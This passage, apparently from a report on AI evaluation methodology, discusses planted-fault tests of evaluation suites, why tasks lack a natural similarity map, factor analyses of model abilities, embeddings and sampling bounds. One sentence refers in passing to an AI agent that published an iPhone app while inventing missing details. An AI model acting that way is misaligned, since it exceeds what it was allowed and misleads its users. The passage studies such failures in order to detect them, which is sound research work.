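With only 50 faults, the true catch rate for defects of this kind could be noticeably higher or lower than the observed 90%. The 95% interval runs from about 78% to about 97%. If the true rate were at the lower end, the suite would have only a 2.5% chance of catching 45 or more faults, and if it were at the upper end, a 2.5% chance of catching 45 or fewer. Even catching all 50 would give an interval of 93% to 100%. Putting the lower end above 95% would take at least 72 faults, with none missed.

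The interval assumes that the 50 faults are a random sample of the defects that matter. If the suite caught all 40 invoice faults but only 5 of 10 date faults, the overall catch rate would still be 90%, but the rate for date faults would be 50%, with an interval of about 19% to 81%. The practice should also run the suite several times on the unaltered model, because a suite that flags every model would catch all 50 faults.

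None of the 50 faults concerns drug clashes. The suite has no items on drug clashes either, so it would miss such a fault if the engineer planted one. Planted faults can therefore confirm a coverage gap, but only if someone thinks to plant one in that gap.

### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

A planted fault is usually a single, clear defect of a kind somebody has imagined. Natural weaknesses can be partial, overlap with one another, or appear only when several conditions coincide. Plumb and colleagues used wrong labels to create their blind spots, and they say it is an open question whether such blind spots differ from natural ones. Planting can also fail, and in the main experiment with photographs, the models learned all the intended blind spots in only 65 of 90 cases. Those models may also have had natural blind spots, which could have affected the results.

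The score also depends on the mixture of planted faults. In the RTLLM audit, 47% of the changes were of one kind, in which part of the circuit keeps its old value when it should take a new one. The tests missed 12% of changes that inverted certain outputs, but 80% of another kind of inversion, so a different mixture would have given the same tests a different score. Some changes may also have no effect on how the circuit behaves. No test could catch these, so counting them as misses makes the tests look worse than they are.

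A low catch rate is easier to interpret than a high one. If a test accepts an adder with its sum inverted, the test has a serious defect, however unusual that fault may be in practice. But a test could catch every planted fault and still miss the mistakes AI models typically make.

An evaluator could make the faults more realistic by copying failures people have already observed. For example, the evaluator could train a model to invent missing details, as the agent that published the iPhone app did, and check whether an existing suite detects this. Ideally, the failures would be ones discovered after the suite was written, so its developers could not have designed items to catch them.

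## Why tasks have no fixed map, and what can be done without one

Planted faults can show that a suite misses a kind of failure. To measure the gap and identify the untested tasks inside it, an evaluator also has to know which tasks are close to one another. In perimetry, the anatomy of the eye largely determines which test locations are close together. Tasks have no such fixed layout, and people who arrange them differently get different maps.

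### What the eye provides

A visual field map relies on five facts about eyes: all eyes share the same positions, distances between positions are measured in degrees, the field has an outer edge, the field has only two dimensions, and damage spreads to neighbouring points along nerve fibres.

Visual field tests use the same positions for everyone, so a clinic can compare a patient with healthy people point by point. Evaluators can also give every model the same prompt, but it may test different things in different models. A long multiplication tests arithmetic in a model that works out the answer itself, and tool use in a model that passes the numbers to a calculator.

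Researchers have no agreed unit for measuring how far apart two tasks are. In *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory*, Thórisson, Bieger and Thorarensen (2016) complained that AI researchers had no framework for classifying tasks and varying them methodically. They outlined one for physical tasks. Ten years later, evaluators arrange tasks by legal category, job family, embedding or rated difficulty, and nobody can convert one arrangement into another.

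The visual field has an outer edge, so a clinic can work out what share of the field a test grid covers. Prompts of a given length also form a finite set, but that set is useless for measuring coverage because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 prompts of 100 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. The tasks people set have no fixed edge, because people keep finding new uses for models.

Two numbers are enough to specify a position in the visual field, but nobody knows how many it would take to specify a task. Attempts to estimate that number from models' scores have given conflicting answers.

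Finally, glaucoma damages bundles of nerve fibres, and each bundle serves a strip of neighbouring points in the visual field. Three adjacent bad points are therefore much stronger evidence of disease than three scattered ones. Evaluators rarely know what causes a model's failures, so they can't tell in advance which tasks a model will fail together. The failures that Shi and colleagues found in world models extended to neighbouring arrangements, but Llama 3.1 70B's failure on Stirling numbers did not extend to its other capabilities in discrete mathematics.

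Even in the eye, whether two points count as neighbours depends on the suspected disease as well as the distance between them. The rows of the 24-2 grid just above and below the horizontal midline are 6 degrees apart, like any other adjacent rows, but the nerve fibres that serve them do not cross the midline. Jones therefore lets users of MEDTEG, the algorithm that adds test points, ignore points on the other side of the midline when predicting a threshold. For suspected hemianopia, the loss of the left or right half of the field, they can ignore points across the vertical midline instead.

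### Similarity depends on which features count

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that things are similar only in some respect, and that the relevant respect changes with who is comparing them and why. At an airport check-in, a bystander may compare bags by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and the passengers by owner and destination. Goodman also imagined three glasses, one of water, one of colourless hydrochloric acid, and one of water with a drop of red dye. The two colourless liquids look most alike, but a thirsty person would group the two glasses of water together.

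Goodman showed that counting shared properties cannot measure similarity if every possible grouping counts as a property, because any two things then share equally many. Satosi Watanabe had derived a closely related result in 1969, the ugly duckling theorem, by which a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

Suppose the medical practice has three documents to process: a short invoice, a long invoice and a long letter. There are eight ways to pick out some, all or none of them, and each corresponds to a property.

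| Property | Short invoice | Long invoice | Long letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a poem | No | No | No |
| Is short | Yes | No | No |
| Is a long invoice | No | Yes | No |
| Is a letter | No | No | Yes |
| Is an invoice | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is long | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is short or a letter | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is an office document | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two invoices share two properties: both are invoices and both are office documents. The two long documents also share two, and so do the short invoice and the letter. For each pair, there are also two properties that neither document has, so every pair agrees on four of the eight. With n things, any two share 2^(n−2) properties.

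Leaving out the property "is short or a letter" is a choice that could be wrong, though most people would make it because the property looks like a trick. If developers had trained a model on short invoices and on letters of every length, this property might separate the documents the model can handle from those it can't.

*Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) proves a general theorem that covers both the ugly duckling and Goodman's "grue". Grue is an invented colour that applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every green emerald examined before that date is also grue, so the observations fit both the prediction that later emeralds will be green and the prediction that they will be blue. Goodman illustrates the problem with points on a graph, where a straight line and a curve can both pass through every point and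 still give different predictions for the next one. An evaluator who predicts results on untested tasks from results on tested ones faces the same difficulty.

Similarity can still be useful. Psychologists have since devised exact measures of it that give each feature a weight and let the weights change with the context, but somebody still has to choose the weights.

Information distance is roughly the length of the shortest computer program that turns one object into another. It seems to require no choice of features, but it avoids the result of Watanabe's theorem by favouring short programs, which is also a choice. Imafuku (2025), in *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work*, connects the measure to the theorem through a setting that works like temperature. At low temperatures the shortest programs dominate, and the result approaches information distance. At high temperatures long programs count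 too, and all objects become equally similar again. No general procedure can calculate information distance exactly, and it may have little to do with how hard a question is for a model. Replacing one drug's name with another changes only a few letters, but it could turn a question the model can answer into one it can't.

The choice of features can decide whether an evaluator notices a weakness at all. Suppose the practice tests a model on documents of four lengths in each of four subjects, with these invented results:

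| Subject | 1 page | 3 pages | 10 pages | 30 pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Appointments | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Referrals | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Prescriptions | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

If the practice puts the 16 tasks in a row from shortest to longest, the failures fill the last four places. De Moraes and colleagues used a rule for visual fields that flags three adjacent bad points, and it would flag these failures. If the practice groups the row by subject instead, with the shortest document first in each, the failures fall in places 4, 8, 12 and 16. No two are adjacent, and the model scores 75% in every subject, so no subject looks weak. An embedding that places texts by meaning would probably be closer to the second arrangement.

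Grouping failures by pairwise similarity can also produce a cluster with no single cause. Goodman describes three discs, one red and blue, one blue and yellow, and one yellow and red. Any two share a colour, but no colour appears on all three. Similarly, a model might fail on a Portuguese text with dates, a table with dates and a Portuguese table. A program could group all three failures even though no single feature occurs in all of them.

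### How many abilities language models have

If tasks have natural axes, the scores of many models might reveal them. Factor analysis is a way to find a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would explain why some scores rise and fall together. If two factors explained nearly all the variation in the scores, an evaluator might hope to draw a two-dimensional map of the tasks.

Researchers disagree about the number of factors. The ADeLe team, which includes researchers at Microsoft, compares three analyses. Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 2023 (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), and Ilić found one in the same year. Burnham, writing for the research group Epoch AI, found two in 2025 with a similar method. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) also reviews these studies. Burnell and colleagues analysed only 29 models,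 while a later study by Ilić and Gignac fitted two factors to 591.

Newer studies have not settled the question. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variation. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found a factor that accounted for almost 70%, but up to three factors were larger than chance would produce. The researchers chose three, although two factors, or more than three, sometimes predicted results better.

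The ADeLe team explains that the number changes because factor analysis detects only differences between models. An ability that all of them have, or that none of them has, will not appear as a factor. Effective dimension has the same limitation. Suppose three models score 20, 50 and 80 on a mathematics test, and each model's score on a Portuguese test matches its mathematics score. The correlation between the tests is 1, and one factor explains all the results. Adding a model that scores 80 in mathematics and 20 in Portuguese, and another with those scores reversed, lowers the correlation to 0. The results then need two factors, although the tests and the first three models haven't changed.

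The choice of tests matters in the same way. An analysis without the Portuguese test could not find a separate ability in Portuguese. According to the ADeLe team, Burnham used mostly reasoning and mathematics benchmarks.

Even a very large selection of models can mislead. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, but many are modified or combined versions of a few original models, so they are not 4,000 independent pieces of evidence. The paper compared six possible structures for the leaderboard's six benchmarks, measuring how well each fitted the correlations between questions and how well it separated right from wrong answers on held-out data.

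| Structure | Error of fit (lower is better) | AUROC on held-back data (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated factors, one for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A general factor that drives six others | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Six correlated factors | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general factor and six unrelated specific ones | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| A general factor and six correlated specific ones | 0.04 | 0.77 |

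The structure that fit the data best was one of the two worst at prediction, probably because it was flexible enough to fit chance patterns in the data. Hardy and colleagues preferred the structure with one general factor and six unrelated specific ones. That makes seven factors, on a leaderboard for which Sha and Zhao calculated an effective dimension of 1.7. Under all six structures, some questions remained correlated in ways the factors did not explain.

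The general factor may largely reflect the size of the models. Kearns points out that human test-takers have no equivalent of a parameter count, so the methods psychologists developed for them don't account for one. When Kearns modelled size separately from ability, the general factor disappeared. The remaining abilities also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a method based on scaling laws, which relate performance to size. Separating size from ability in this way resembles correcting a visual field map for a cataract.

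Factor analysis can still summarise how a given set of models differs on a given set of tests. But the resulting axes depend on which models and tests were included, so an evaluator can't assume that a new model will differ from the others along the same axes.

### What nearness in an embedding means

Embeddings give every text a position, so they look like a ready-made map. The usual measure of nearness is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers a and b:

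cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

A value of 1 means that they point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles.

Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, tested whether nearness by this measure goes with similar performance. They used four older language models, BERT and three of its relatives, and computed three embeddings of each sentence: the average over its tokens, the embedding of a special token meant to stand for the whole sentence, and the embedding of a token picked at random. They then trained simple classifiers on each kind of embedding for 216 language tasks.

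The distance between embeddings did not predict how similarly they performed. In the model RoBERTa, the three embeddings of a sentence were close together but gave very different results on the tasks. In two other models, Electra and DeBERTa, the average and the whole-sentence embedding were almost at right angles but performed about equally well. Nastase and Merlo also used one kind of Electra embedding to train a network to recognise the order of phrases in a sentence. The network still worked on the other kinds, so embeddings that looked unrelated held the same information in the same form.

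An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a task depends only on the third number in a list. The lists (10, 0, 1) and (0, 10, 1) are equivalent for that task but have a cosine of only 0.01, while (10, 0, 1) and (10, 0, −1) are opposites but have a cosine of 0.98. The large numbers dominate the cosine, and they may have nothing to do with the task.

The study compares different embeddings of the same sentence, so it does not show that a chatbot's results on two neighbouring prompts are unrelated. Zhou and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Their embedding-based predictor did fairly well on new questions from familiar tasks, but no better than guessing on new benchmarks. An embedding map may therefore help fill small gaps between tested questions, but it is a poor guide to unfamiliar kinds of task.

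### Reliability between known points

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, works out what would follow if tasks did have positions and distances. In this economic model, tasks lie along a line. The AI knows the right answer at scattered points and estimates the answers between them. The right answers vary randomly along the line, so estimates become less reliable further from a known point. In a gap of length X, the expected squared error at a distance d from one end is

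d(X − d) / X.

The error is zero at both ends and largest in the middle, and its average over the gap is X/6.

Users spend more time in long gaps than a simple average of the gaps suggests. Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge, with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but the long spans make up 80% of the distance across, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If known points occur at random, the average user is in a gap twice the average length. A benchmark with one question for each gap would then report half the error that users encounter.

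Such a benchmark would also reward the wrong improvements. Adding a known point in the middle of an 8-metre gap reduces the average user's error 16 times as much as adding one in the middle of a 2-metre gap, but the benchmark would score the two improvements equally. Adding known points everywhere shortens all the gaps without making them more even, which could explain why better models still fail unexpectedly.

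Gans then asks how fast a user could learn where the AI is reliable. The user tests one task at a time and predicts the rest with a Gaussian process, whose assumed correlations express which tasks the user considers similar. For one common choice of correlations, an upper limit on the largest remaining uncertainty after t tests is proportional to

(log t)^(d+1) / t,

where d is the number of dimensions. After 1,000 tests, leaving out the constants, this is about 0.05 in one dimension, 0.33 in two and 109 in five. The limit is a guarantee rather than a forecast, so learning might go faster, but in five dimensions the guarantee is worthless at that stage.

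In Gans's model, an old map can also hide progress, because a user who avoids tasks that an earlier AI handled badly may never discover that its successor can do them. An evaluator who stops testing tasks that earlier AIs did well may miss that a new AI does worse at some of them, a possibility Gans rules out by assumption.

The model is theoretical and takes distances between tasks as given. It shows why an uneven map would matter but not how to draw one.

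An experiment in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, October 2026) suggests that gaps in what a model has seen are only part of the explanation. Tsiokos trained small networks on a game simple enough that every position can be checked. In each round, four weights go into five slots. The total in the first slot makes the board low (12 or less), high (24 or more) or neutral. A high board turns a hidden switch on, a low board turns it off, and a neutral board leaves it unchanged. The switch determines how likely each category is in the next round, and the network has to predict those probabilities.

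The networks' predictions were almost perfect on average, but on some specially constructed sequences they were as wrong as if the switch had been in the opposite position. Tsiokos also ran all 24,435 boards through three networks from a later round of training, and they misread 58, 328 and 87 boards. In each network, at least 88% of the misread boards had a first-slot total within one unit of 12 or 24, although only 3.8% of all boards do.

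These failures form two narrow bands on a map arranged by the first-slot total, but they would probably look scattered on a map arranged by the total in another slot. Tsiokos knew which arrangement to use because he had designed the game. An evaluator of a large language model usually doesn't know which intermediate quantities a task requires, let alone which ones the model calculates badly.

Other experiments changed the network but not its training data, so gaps in the data can't explain the differences in their results. In one, the networks had also learned to calculate the slot totals but did not use them in their predictions. Connecting the totals to the predictions cut the misreadings from 331, 725 and 637 to 117, 43 and 39. In another, the networks received the exact totals. They misread 0, 0 and 2 boards when each possible total had its own input, and 317, 121 and 10 when the totals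 were given as fractions.

Tsiokos found no clear cause for 19 of the 42 failures in a set of sequences with large errors. The networks had only about 40,000 parameters, and nobody has yet shown that large models fail near hidden cut-offs in the same way.

### Choosing the axes in advance

Evaluators can also choose the axes themselves and check whether they are useful. The ADeLe team rates every task on 18 fixed scales and judges the scales by how well they predict success on unseen tasks. It reports that the initial choice matters little as long as researchers test the predictions and keep the scales that help. The OECD published a different set in 2025, in which experts rather than test results determine each model's level, and Google DeepMind proposed another in March 2026.

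This is a reasonable answer to Goodman, who accepted that laboratory methods could set a standard measure of similarity for something like colour if several methods agreed closely. He added that such methods create the measure rather than discover it. Similarly, good predictions would justify using ADeLe's scales without showing that tasks really have 18 dimensions.

The scales stay the same when a new model appears, which is an advantage over factor analysis. But the evaluator still has to run the model on many rated tasks, and a strong model such as OpenAI's o1 may fail too few of them for good predictions.

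New kinds of task are harder to deal with because they may make demands that none of the scales covers, and the ratings will then make them look easier than they are. For example, a short instruction to drag a small object across a screen requires little knowledge or reasoning but precise control of a pointer. The ADeLe team describes the scales as a first version, notes that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since, and invites other researchers to help define later versions. Good average predictions also don't rule out a narrow weakness, since one that affects 1 task in 500 would hardly change the AUROC.

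### Learning distances and stating assumptions

Distances learned from models' shared failures, as in ProEval, can reveal connections between tasks that are not apparent from their wording, such as the shared difficulty of the 30-page documents. *A picture of the space of typical learnable tasks* (2022) earlier compared tasks through the predictions of networks trained on them. Predictions contain more information than error rates because two networks can fail equally often but make different mistakes. The researchers found signs that typical tasks share a structure with few dimensions.

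Distances learned in this way depend on the models that supplied the results. In Sha and Zhao's data, the correlation between mathematics and multi-step reasoning changed sign depending on the group of models, so two such tasks could be close together on a map built from one group and far apart on a map built from another. A new model trained differently from its predecessors could therefore have a weakness that affects tasks the old map places far apart. A new kind of task has no earlier results to learn from, so the evaluator has to use embeddings or ratings until several models have tried it.

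In *Position*, Jo and Wilson (2026) ask evaluators to state their assumptions about how ability produces answers. They compare several theories developed for testing people. The simplest treats a score as true ability plus random error, and so gives every question equal weight. Item response theory accounts for question difficulty. In some versions, two models with equal accuracy can receive different ability estimates because they failed different questions.

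Another theory lists the separate skills that each question requires. In one version, a model needs all of them, and its chance of success is

- 1 − s if it has every required skill, where s is the chance of a slip, and
- g if it lacks any of them, where g is the chance of a lucky guess.

These two chances correspond to the lapse and guess rates in perimetry. In another version, any one of the skills is enough, as when a problem can be solved in several ways.

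Suppose a model fails a question that involves reading both Portuguese and a table. If the failure was not a slip, the first version implies that the model lacks at least one of those skills, and the second implies that it lacks both. So the same failure would mark different areas on a map, depending on the theory.

The wording of a question adds another difficulty. Jo and Wilson write the score on question i as

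φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + εᵢ,

where θᵢ is the model's real ability on the question, s(xᵢ) is the effect of the particular wording, and εᵢ is random error. (This s is different from the chance of a slip.) A benchmark usually contains only one wording of each question, so an evaluator can't separate the first two terms. If a model scores 40% on one wording and 80% on four others, its average is 72%, and an evaluator who saw only the first would report a much deeper weakness. Jo and Wilson provide a form, the Evaluation Card, for recording and justifying such assumptions.

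Stating the assumptions lets other people check whether they still hold for a new model. For example, an assumed low guess rate may be wrong for a model that is better at spotting clues in multiple-choice options. A new kind of task may also require a skill missing from the list, which the form can't supply. Jo and Wilson don't argue that any one theory is correct, so two careful evaluators could fill in the form differently and draw different conclusions from the same results.

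### Sampling without a map

An evaluator who only wants to know how often a model fails doesn't need to know which tasks are close together. It is enough to draw tasks at random from a stated distribution, such as all the requests that the medical practice received last month, and count the failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent draws is

(1 − p)^n.

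If the failure rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 draws is about 5%. The practice can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1% if it draws 300 requests and the model handles all of them correctly. For n draws with no failures, this limit is approximately 3/n.

The result holds regardless of the shape of the weaknesses or the number of dimensions the tasks have, but it doesn't locate any weakness. Suppose the model misses 65% of drug clashes and gets everything else right. If drug clashes make up 2% of requests, the overall failure rate is 1.3%, and 300 draws have a 98% chance of including at least one failure. If they make up only 0.2%, the rate is 0.13%, and the sample has a 68% chance of containing no failures. In that case, the practice would correctly conclude that the model fails on fewer than 1% of requests, but would not know that it misses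 most drug clashes.

Drawing a separate sample for each category on a list gives more detail and still needs no distances, but it takes many more tests. With 20 categories and 300 clean draws in each, the 1% limit has 95% confidence in each category taken alone. To have 95% confidence in all 20 limits together, the practice would need about 600 clean draws in each category, or 12,000 in total. Even then, it could miss a weakness confined to a small part of a category.

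A new model needs its own test, because the old results apply only to the model that produced them. The method works for any model, provided that the answers can be marked correctly and the new model has not seen them. The old limit does not cover new kinds of task. If a new kind of request grows to 5% of the practice's work, the 1% limit applies only to the other 95%. If the model fails every new request, the overall failure rate could be as high as 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or about 6%, and the practice cannot rule this out until it draws a new sample.
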